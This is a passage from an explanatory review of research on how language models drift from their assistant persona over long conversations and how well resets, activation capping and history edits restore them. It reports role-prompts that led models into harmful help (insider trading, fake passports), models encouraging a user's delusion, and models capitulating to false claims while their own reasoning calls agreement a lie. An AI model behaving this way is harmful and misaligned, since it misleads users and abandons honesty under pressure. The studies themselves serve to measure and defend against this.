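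To find the direction for the ordinary assistant character, Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models (Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) play up to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The models answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model filtered out answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and for the model answering as itself, and subtracted the average over the fully played roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, points from playing a character towards being the usual assistant.

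A model's position on the axis is its projection, a single number that measures how far its activations lie in that direction. The researchers also pushed activations along the axis to test whether this changed the models' behaviour. Pushing away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. Qwen, asked where it came from while playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made some models write mystical, theatrical prose.

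GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 then played the user in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

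Coding may be less safe in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in models working as coding agents over long sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps.

The axis measures distance from the usual assistant, which isn't the same as harm. Lu and colleagues first gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The further Qwen was from the assistant on the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the second, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

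### What the latest message can do

Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position in the reply that follows. They converted about 15,000 messages into numbers representing their meaning and fitted a regression. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

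A user's message can predict the model's next position well without predicting how far the model moves, because the distance also depends on where the model started. Suppose two users both ask for a checklist. One has been discussing machine consciousness, and the model is at 10 on the axis. The other has been fixing a spreadsheet, and the model is at 38. If requests for checklists lead to a position of about 40, the model moves about 30 points in the first conversation and about 2 in the second.

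The latest-message account fits this measure of persona best. If influence simply accumulated, the checklist request would add a similar amount in both conversations, so it would predict the change in position better than the position itself. The researchers found instead that it predicts the position better.

Drift also depends on the content of the messages. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on itself, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. A bounded task such as "Give me a plain budget for the trip" might therefore bring the assistant back more effectively than a discussion of why it keeps talking like a captain.

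The regression doesn't prove this because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the messages depended on the conversations they came from. One simulated user complained that the model was "still hedging", which makes sense only after the model has hedged. A message like that carries information about the earlier turns, and the regression attributes all of it to the message. Even a short question can reveal whether it comes from a coding session or a philosophical discussion. To separate the effect of a message from that of the earlier turns, researchers would have to put the same message after different histories and compare the replies with the reply in a clean context.

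One of their case studies comes closer to a test of recovery. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped far from the assistant. Its position returned to the normal range after the user asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The user then asked how to get a fake passport. Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had consistently given unethical help earlier in the conversation. The ordinary questions had helped without any explicit reset, but Qwen hadn't fully recovered, even though its position had returned to normal.

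In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a similar partial return. They studied a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones in an empty context. Then they gave the model a prewritten conversation in which an assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards the direction was reversed for questions about chakras, with false answers on the side where true ones had been. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on those questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general science facts.

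The researchers added one more exchange, in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the assistant criticises its own earlier claims. This moved the activations substantially back towards the correct answers, but not all the way, even though it was a fairly generous verbal reset in which the assistant openly admitted its mistakes.

In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. Slow accumulation alone doesn't easily explain such quick reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations change to fit whichever role it is playing.

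Other evidence counts against relying on the latest message alone. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) labels each reply according to whether it shows a certain behaviour, then estimates how often the next reply has the same label. If a drifted reply follows a drifted one 70% of the time, and a normal reply follows a normal one 80% of the time, those probabilities add up to 1.5. They would add up to 1 if the previous reply made no difference. The measured totals were generally above 1 in open models, so behaviour tends to persist from one reply to the next, although a run of similar user messages could produce some of that persistence.

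The latest message may therefore restore a model's usual voice more easily than it changes the advice, such as the €260 hotel. The Assistant Axis would probably not detect this kind of contextual inertia, because it measures the model's character and not the quality of its advice. Some of the training methods described later are meant to correct this inertia.

### Holding the model in place

If a drifting model moves in a known direction, a developer can stop it from moving too far. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At chosen layers, it changes the activations *h* like this:

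*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 10 and the model is at 13, the difference is 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the model is at 4, the difference is −6, and subtracting −6 times *v* moves the model 6 toward the assistant, to 10.

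The name is confusing because the formula sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which uses the same family of methods, calls this kind of limit a floor and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

Ordinary steering adds the same push to every token. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so enough turns in character could outweigh it. A floor instead adds whatever is needed at each token to reach the threshold. It adds nothing when the model is already above the threshold, which is why Anthropic describes it as a lighter intervention.

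Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives the figure as roughly 50%. Without capping, prompts like these succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models in the study. A 60% reduction from a starting rate of 80% would leave harmful replies to 32% of the prompts.

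Capping didn't noticeably reduce the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that holding a model to its assistant character might weaken that ability.

They also replayed some of the worst conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" without capping, but hedged and didn't encourage the delusion with it. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped version recognised signs of serious emotional distress.

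These replays show that capping can prevent drift, but not that it can reverse drift once it has happened. Capping was active at every token, so the model never produced the bad replies that would otherwise have stayed in its context. A later section describes a failed attempt to reverse drift in long coding sessions by steering activations.

The meaning of a fixed direction may also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma along a direction that made it say yes more often in an empty context. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say no more often, though after a conversation about consciousness it still worked roughly as intended. That direction was not the Assistant Axis, but the result is a good reason to test capping late in long conversations.

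Steering also often changes behaviours it doesn't target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs it tested, many of which changed the length of replies. Capping intervenes less often, so it may cause fewer side effects.

Capping requires access to the model's weights and the software that runs them, so developers can use it but ChatGPT users can't. Lu and colleagues tested open models without reasoning training, none of which was among the most capable of its time.

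Capping also works the same way whether or not the user wants a character. It doesn't necessarily block all role-play, since in the insider-trading conversation the capped Qwen still accepted the role while refusing or redirecting the harmful requests. But *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that suppressing some of the internal features active in stories made the assistant comment on the story or give the characters its own mannerisms. While the Lisbon user was still enjoying the captain, a strict floor might have reduced the character to a travel assistant that used an occasional nautical word. A developer could turn capping on only after the user asks to stop, but by then the captain's speeches would already be in the context, and Lu and colleagues didn't test that case.

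## Experiments on wrong turns and changes of topic

Researchers can also measure drift without looking inside the network, by comparing how a model does the same task with and without a surrounding conversation. Some of these experiments lead the model to misread a task, and others change the subject abruptly. Both kinds show how the conversation affects the model, and so what a reset has to overcome.

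### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Much of this work starts from a 2025 experiment by Laban and Hayashi, who took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the details one message at a time. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. But if the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have divided 60 by 20 and answered three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer.

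Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so it could respond if the assistant asked a question. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Besides maths, the tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, table captions and summaries of documents.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which could have lost information. To check, the researchers joined the pieces into a list and sent them in a single message. Models then scored 95.1% of what they had scored with the original instruction. When the pieces arrived one by one, scores fell by 39% on average across 15 models, though the drop varied widely by task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3% on software commands, but only from 54.8 to 46.2 points on table captions.

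The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether models had lost ability or consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and inconsistency by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16% and inconsistency rose by 112%, so good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The gap was still around 30 points when the researchers set the randomness in the models' word choice to its minimum, because one different word early on can change everything that follows.

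Models can fail often even when their measured loss of ability is small. On four of the six tasks, each run either passes or fails, so a model that gets an instruction right in six runs out of ten counts as having full ability on it. Most of the tasks were still possible in conversation, but a user who tried only once would often get a wrong answer.

One variation comes close to a test of recovery. After the user had given all the pieces and the assistant had still failed, the user told it that its earlier answers were wrong, listed every piece again, and asked for another attempt. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. The same list in an empty chat gave 90.9%. The user's last message contained everything the model needed, so most of the remaining 14-point gap is probably due to the failed conversation still influencing its answers. GPT-4o mini also made up only about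 half of the difference between its original score and its score in an empty chat.

The number of turns alone doesn't explain the fall. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. They could add each new pair to the end of the translation. The models had trouble when a new piece of information changed the whole answer.

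The models also relied too heavily on the first and last messages and too little on those in the middle, and their longer replies contained more assumptions. In the 2026 version of the paper, Laban and Hayashi report that warning the models in advance that the instruction might be incomplete and spread over several turns improved scores by only about 1%.

That version describes the experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural dialogue. It was easier than a real chat in some ways, because the simulated user never changed their mind and always supplied every fact eventually, and the assistant got credit for its best attempt. But few real users would reveal only one small fact per message, so the 39% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations fail.

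### Results on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. When the instruction came in pieces instead of all at once, scores on a scale of 0 to 100 fell by 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions, but Luna kept more of its score when they came in pieces.

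Comparing the two papers' figures would overstate progress, because much of the difference must come from how the test was run. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, averaged across the six tasks in the same way, and 19 in this one. Comparing Luna with GPT-4o within the newer study is fairer and shows an improvement of about 6 points. The researchers also edited the conversation histories to see whether the losses would shrink, which a later section covers.

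The original experiment found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did no better than others. But when *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) later tested five model families with reasoning switched on and off, reasoning raised their scores on long conversations by 7 to 14 points. It helped least with the tendency to act too early, which is how many of the wrong turns in the split-instruction test begin. Training may help more with that tendency, since *Found in Conversation* (2026) used it to largely close the gap in small models, as a later section describes.

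Other tests also show lower scores after the first turn. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up. But follow-up questions may be harder, and neither result compares a follow-up with the same request in a clean context. *ToolTurns* adds that its judge didn't see the evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests, so the judge may have marked down answers that reused that evidence. *TurnWise* (2026) does compare models with their own single-turn performance, and GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns.

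### Rewording or conversation

The list of joined pieces matters even more when an assistant searches for documents before it answers. Handa and Azad (2026, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*) split 750 factual questions that require several linked facts. For example, a user might describe a programme as created by "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire" and leave the assistant to work out who that is. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answered the questions in 1.5 million simulated conversations, both with seven search methods and without search.

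The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct one. The drop in score from the original question to the joined pieces measures the effect of rewording, and any further drop when the pieces arrive separately measures the effect of spreading the question over a conversation. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Search method | Score with original question | Lost to rewording | Lost to conversation | Total lost |
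|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25, which matches keywords | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 (a gain) | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG, which looks up names in a network of facts | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Without a search, rewording caused more than half of the loss, but in Laban and Hayashi's experiment it caused only about 5 of the 39 percentage points lost. Researchers who compared only the original question with the full conversation would wrongly attribute the loss from rewording to the conversation.

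Rewording the question hurt BM25 so much that conversation appears to help it. BM25 found 46% of the passages it needed with the original question and 19% with the joined pieces. In the conversation, it searched again after every message, and its searches together found 35%. Chatty wording hardly affected HippoRAG because it uses a language model to pick out the names in a question before it searches.

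Even when the assistant found every necessary passage both with the original question and in the conversation, it scored 11.6 points lower in the conversation. It had the evidence but often failed to put it together. The drop also varied widely between models. Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points on average. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, though its answers varied almost twice as much from run to run.

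### Switching to an unrelated task

In all these experiments, the user wants the same thing throughout. A change of topic should be easier in one respect, because the new request doesn't depend on the old answer. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether the old task still affects the new one.

They filled a conversation with examples of one task, such as summarizing news, and then gave the model a different one, such as a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra. The earlier answers in the conversation were all correct, so the model had no mistakes to recover from. Their measure of sensitivity compares the model with itself in an empty chat:

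*τ* = average of log [ *P*(*r*\* | *u*) / *P*(*r*\* | *u*, *h*) ]

Here *u* is the new request, *h* is the earlier conversation, and *r*\* is the answer the model gives to *u* when it has no history. If the history lowers the probability of that answer from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A value of zero means the history made no difference, and a negative value means it made the model more confident in its original answer. The value measures residual influence but doesn't show whether it is harmful. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities, so the researchers couldn't do this for OpenAI's models.

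The effects on accuracy were mixed. After six news summaries, the algebra scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B fell by between 8% and 23%, although GPT-3.5's fall was smaller than its margin of error. After six film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative, Llama's algebra score fell by 13% but Mistral's rose by 12%. When the new task was classifying reviews, most scores changed by less than 3%. The results had little to do with how different the two tasks seemed. These models are now very old, and the experiment is mainly useful for its method of comparing a model's answer after a change of task with its answer in a clean context.

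### Recognising a new topic

*Beyond Continuity*, published in May 2026, asked models directly whether the subject had changed. The researchers, from Netflix, joined the openings of two unrelated conversations to make each test conversation. The user's first message from the second conversation counted as a "pivot", and all other messages counted as "refinements" of the current topic. Some conversations contained factual questions based on Wikipedia, and others small talk between people playing assigned characters.

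At each turn, the model had to write a short answer, label the user's message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier messages that were relevant to it. At a pivot, the correct list was empty. The over-carry rate is the share of pivots at which the model listed at least one earlier message:

over-carry rate = pivots with a non-empty list ÷ all pivots

The table shows six of the ten models. The pivot score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model detects most pivots and rarely labels a refinement as a pivot.

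| Model | Factual questions: pivot score | Factual questions: over-carry | Small talk: pivot score | Small talk: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 44.6% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2% | 0.55 | 94.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 24.8% |

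o3 almost never carried old messages over between factual questions, but it did so at nearly a third of the topic changes in small talk. Llama carried them over around 90% of the time in both kinds of conversation.

GPT-4o mini detected changes of subject in small talk well enough to get the highest pivot score of all ten models, but it still listed old messages as relevant at every pivot.

Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, shows why a low over-carry rate isn't enough. It must have labelled many ordinary follow-ups as new topics. *Beyond Continuity* attributes Phi-4's poor pivot scores to missed pivots, but the model also scored low on refinements. Most messages were refinements, so missed pivots alone could not have lowered those scores so much. A model that always gave an empty list would have an over-carry rate of zero, but in the Lisbon chat it would drop the €1,500 along with the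 Captain. The researchers didn't measure how often models dropped messages they still needed, because people would have had to judge which ones were necessary.

Later pivots were harder to detect. As the researchers moved the change of topic from the second user message towards the twentieth, most models' pivot scores fell, though more gradually for reasoning models. Over-carrying went up and down without a clear trend.

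Reasoning seems to help, but these results don't prove it. All four reasoning models had over-carry rates below 3% on factual questions, where o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best pivot scores. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, had the lowest over-carry rate in small talk. The experiment also didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so the reasoning models may have done well for other reasons.

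A phrase such as "switching gears" at the start of the new message improved every model's pivot score, but it had less effect on what models carried over. In small talk, it cut o3's over-carry rate from 30.9% to 17.6%. Llama's pivot score rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but its over-carry rate fell only from 94.5% to 92.7%. On factual questions, Gemma 3 12B carried over more often with the phrase than without it. Announcing a change of topic is easy and probably worth doing, but it may only make the model better at naming the change.

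Newer models have replaced all ten of those tested, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The test's design also has limits that would apply to newer models. Real conversations rarely jump from one stranger's chat to another's. People often change the subject only partly, as when the Lisbon user asks, "What about Porto?", and the test has no label for that. The correct answer is also debatable in small talk, because the instructions told models to list messages consistent with the current speaker's character. A model that treated the speaker as the same person throughout could reasonably have listed some messages from the earlier chat.

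The larger problem is that the researchers didn't score the models' short answers. A model could list no old messages and still recommend the Captain's hotel, or list one and still answer well. Over-carrying is therefore only a warning sign that old messages may be influencing the answer.

### Contradicting a commitment and forgetting it

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) distinguishes two ways an assistant can fail to keep to what it and the user agreed earlier. Suppose a user says that Bob can't attend a meeting on Tuesday. If the assistant's running list of rules later includes both "Bob is not on Tuesday" and "Bob is on Tuesday", the list contains a contradiction. If the list still says that Bob is not on Tuesday but the assistant's schedule puts him there anyway, the assistant has in effect forgotten the rule, and software that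 checked only the list would miss the error.

Kawada tested four open models on 816 problems about schedules, seating plans and logic puzzles. Each problem lasted four to ten turns, and the user added one to three rules per turn. A program checked whether the recorded rules were consistent and whether the model's answer obeyed them. When either check failed, one version of the system reported the problem to the model and let it retry up to twice. This feedback improved accuracy by 1.8 to 15 percentage points over the best method without it. Forgetting accounted for 98% to 100% of the remaining errors.

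That figure probably understates how common contradictions are in ordinary use. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so the rules could conflict only if the system recorded one wrongly. A real user who says "not Tuesday" and later "Tuesday is fine" creates a conflict that the assistant has to resolve.

Some of the errors may also have causes other than forgetting. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered correctly 93% of the time on the first turn and 40% on the tenth. By the last turn, a problem had about 12 rules on average, and seating eight people under 12 rules is harder than under two. Laban and Hayashi would have given the models all the rules in one message, but Kawada didn't, so the conversation may be responsible for only part of the fall.

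The distinction is still useful for judging a reset. An assistant may correctly repeat the Lisbon user's spending limit and still propose a plan that exceeds it, so somebody has to add up the plan's costs.

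## Experiments on asking a model to start over

Few of the experiments described so far have the user ask the model to disregard something said earlier. Shnaidman tested this directly. A simulated user pushes a wrong answer, withdraws it and asks the question again, to measure how much the withdrawn claim still influences the model.

### The same question in three contexts

Each test uses a multiple-choice question, such as whether toads are frogs. A program picks a wrong option at random, such as "No, toads and frogs are different species", and uses the same one with every model. In the clean context, the model receives only the question. In the second context, the user argues for the wrong option in three messages, from "I think the answer might be" to "The correct answer is definitely", and the model answers after each one. In the third, the user continues that conversation by suggesting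 that the model "maybe ignore" the earlier preference, then tells it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only.

Shnaidman reads the probability that a model gives to each option letter instead of having it write out a final answer. These probabilities can reveal an influence too weak to change the answer. The main measure is the hysteresis gap. In physics, a system shows hysteresis when it still depends on its past, like iron that stays magnetic after the magnet is removed.

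hysteresis gap = *P*(pushed answer after the reset) − *P*(same answer in a clean context)

The subtraction matters because models sometimes choose a wrong answer even when nobody pushes it. The table shows results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The experiment used 500 questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects.

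| Model and questions | Clean context | After pressure | After reset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.262 |

After the reset, the smallest model's probability of giving the wrong answer was still 0.499 higher than without pressure (0.665 versus 0.166). Pressure had raised that probability by 0.731, so the reset removed less than a third of the increase. For the 7B model on the same questions, the reset removed nearly all of the increase, and the remaining 0.011 is small enough to be due to chance.

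The larger model did much worse on MMLU-Pro, and so did the others. All seven models in the experiment had a gap of at least 0.18 there. One likely reason is that they didn't know many of the answers. They got only 27% to 46% of these questions right in a clean context, so they had less knowledge to set against the user's claim. Averaged over all seven models and both sets of questions, the probability of the answer the user pushed rose from 0.10 to 0.85 under pressure and fell to 0.40 after the reset.

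### Which requests restored the baseline

Shnaidman compared eight ways of resetting on 14 pairs, each combining one of seven models with one of two sets of questions. A pair counts as recovered only if it meets five conditions. The probability of the pushed answer must be within 0.025 of its value in the clean context. Accuracy can be at most one percentage point lower than in the clean context, and the probability of the correct answer at most 0.025 lower. The last two conditions check that the model hasn't simply become less certain. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options, can rise by at most 0.1, and the probability of the top option can fall by at most 0.1.

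| Reset | What the model reads | Pairs recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | The whole history, then a request to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| Retraction | The whole history, then "I was wrong earlier" | 2 |
| System-level reset | The whole history, with a system prompt that warns of incorrect pressure | 2 |
| Self-verification | The whole history, then a request to check the facts before answering | 3 |
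| Neutral summary | A note that some options came up and no claim counts as verified | 11 |
| Rebuilt factual state | The question, with earlier claims marked as excluded | 12 |
| Truncation | The reset request and the question | 14 |
| Deletion | The question | 14 |

The first four rows differ very clearly from the last four. Giving a reason, as the retraction does, recovered no more pairs than a bare request. Moving the request into the system prompt also recovered no more pairs, though the two Gemma models had no separate system prompt and read the request as part of the user's last message.

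The ordinary reset passed in only two of 14 cases, but it was not necessarily useless in the other 12. Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, with its gap of 0.011, is one of the failures. It got 350 of the 500 questions right in a clean context. After the reset it got 51 of those wrong and 34 others right, for a total of 333. That drop of 3.4 percentage points exceeds the limit of one. Qwen2.5-14B also failed, although the reset brought the pushed answer down from 0.933 to 0.113, compared with 0.076 in a clean context. A user would probably be happy with either result most of the time.

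An average gap can hide lost answers. After a conversation in which the user had taken everything back, the model got 51 of the questions it could otherwise answer wrong, or about one in seven. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share was 85%.

The count of two passes may be slightly too high. In the published figures, only two pairs ended within 0.025 of their clean value, and one of them is the Qwen2.5-7B pair that failed on accuracy. The other counted pass was probably Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, which gave the pushed answer less probability after the reset than in a clean context. Its gap of −0.058 should also be a failure under the stated rule.

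Deletion and truncation, at the bottom of the table, both have perfect scores. Deletion could not have failed, because it leaves exactly the same prompt as the clean context. Truncation's score is more informative. It removes only the history and keeps the reset request, so its score shows that the request does no harm on its own.

The neutral summary is a fixed text that never names the pushed answer, so its three failures must come from the different wording of the prompt rather than the false claim. A reset can therefore fail the strict conditions even when the false claim has no residual influence. This may explain some of the narrow failures among the verbal resets, but not gaps of 0.5. Shnaidman also wrote the summary and the rebuilt state in advance, knowing what to leave out, which is easier than summarizing a real conversation in which nobody has marked the false claims.

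### Removing the pressure one message at a time

For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the user's pushing step by step and kept the reset request at the end.

| What remains of the pressure | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All three messages | 0.462 |
| The weak and medium messages | 0.408 |
| The weak message only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

Removing the most forceful message reduced the gap least. More than half of the original gap remained when the only message left was "I think the answer might be". This resembles the formula described earlier, in which each further example adds less than the one before. However, the messages were removed in a fixed order, and removing the weak message first might have given different figures.

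The practical lesson for somebody who can edit a conversation is to go back to where the trouble started. In the Lisbon chat, deleting the speech about the €260 hotel but leaving the first few exchanges with the Captain would probably solve only part of the problem.

### Could something else explain the gap?

To test whether a long conversation distracts a model regardless of its content, Shnaidman replaced the pressure with an equally long exchange of neutral reminders to be factual. The average gap was −0.007, compared with 0.303 after pressure, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

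In another version, the user pushed the correct answer just as confidently. After the reset, the models gave that answer an average probability of 0.755. Shnaidman takes this to show that confident repetition isn't harmful by itself. That is true, but the figure is also well above what these models would be likely to reach unaided, so the user's pushing seems to have still influenced them after the reset here too, this time toward the correct answer.

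In the next control, the user merely mentioned the wrong answer once instead of arguing, and the assistant replied that it would rely on facts.

| Earlier mention of the wrong answer | Average gap after a reset |
|---|---|
| None | −0.002 |
| "A previous user claimed" it, and the claim isn't evidence | 0.046 |
| It is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| "Some people mention" it | 0.165 |
| The user pushes it three times | 0.303 |

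Shnaidman concludes that mentioning the claim doesn't fully explain the effect. It does seem to explain a good part, since one neutral sentence produced more than half the gap that three rounds of pressure did. Marking the claim as false from the start reduced its influence considerably but didn't remove it.

Finally, the models might have been repeating the letter of the pushed answer rather than choosing the answer itself. To test this, Shnaidman shuffled the options after the pressure and the reset so that the pushed answer had a new letter. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model tested this way, chose the old letter about as often as expected by chance. On TruthfulQA, it chose the pushed answer under its new letter 55% of the time, down from 73% before the shuffle. The model was mostly following the answer's content, though the familiar letter may have had some effect.

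### Adding the right answer

Another condition kept the whole history but added a block of "trusted evidence" before the final question. Accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% with an ordinary reset, and the models chose the pushed answer 4.3% of the time, compared with 41.2% with the reset.

The evidence came from the benchmark's own answer key, which a deployed system would not have. On MMLU-Pro the models reached 90.3%, about twice the best score any of them achieved in a clean context. They were repeating an answer they had been given more than recovering their earlier judgement. Still, it is encouraging that the old false claims did not stop the models from using a good source. If the Lisbon user and the assistant have agreed that the trams are free, looking up the fares may correct the budget better than a third request to forget the claim, but there is no equivalent source to look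 up when the problem is tone.

### Would current models recover?

*Reset Is Not Recovery* tested seven open models, all with at most 14 billion parameters and all old by the time the paper appeared. Nobody seems to have published the same test on current commercial models. The test is also quite artificial because it uses multiple-choice questions and scripted insistence. In exploratory trials where models wrote free answers, Shnaidman found a weaker effect that varied more between models.

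The experiment also doesn't show whether the model was following the user's claim or its own replies, because by the time of the reset it had usually agreed with the wrong answer, perhaps several times. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. In one condition the user suggests a wrong solution, and in the other it appears as the assistant's own earlier reply. Their models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and mistakes in the context cut scores by 38% on maths problems and 40% on coding. Repeating a mistake five times was worse than making it once. These tests show that stronger models are also vulnerable to bad context, but they don't show whether a reset would help, because the user never corrects anything.

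There is good evidence that current models still give way under pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a stubborn user who argues for a false belief for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions containing a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra ended up asserting the falsehood in 65% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 74%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97%. In a few of those conversations, the model got the question wrong at the start. Each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave in, so the user never had a chance to take the claim back.

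These models might recover more easily than Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed replies in which the model gave in. In its reasoning, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie, but it then agreed with a user who believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A model that already has the right answer may only need to be told that it can say so, though this is a guess and would be easy to test.

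Studies of models as judges come closer to testing an instruction to ignore something. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade short texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note of an earlier score. These earlier scores, which were random and always below the pass mark, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The researchers tried adding a warning to disregard the note with one model on one task, and it didn't reduce the effect. The same kind of warning did improve accuracy in a second experiment, on company data with human labels.

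Models don't always follow misleading information of this kind. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it, and concludes that the effect depends on the task and the form of the information. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description affected how unpleasant models said a task was. Telling the models to treat that wording as cosmetic made no significant difference for Gemini or Grok. Claude Opus 4.5 responded by not using the tool at all, which doesn't show that it could have ignored the wording.

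### Why the old text keeps its influence

A typical language model computes the activations for each token from that token and the ones before it, so later tokens can't change them. A correction therefore can't change what the model computed for the original statement.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) uses very short texts to measure how a corrected statement affects what a model writes next. One text says that the meeting is on Thursday, then "Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model has to continue the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a comparison version, the dinner is on Thursday instead, so the word "Thursday" appears equally often. In eight of nine open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were about 2 to 10 times higher when the text had first put the meeting on Thursday than in the comparison version.

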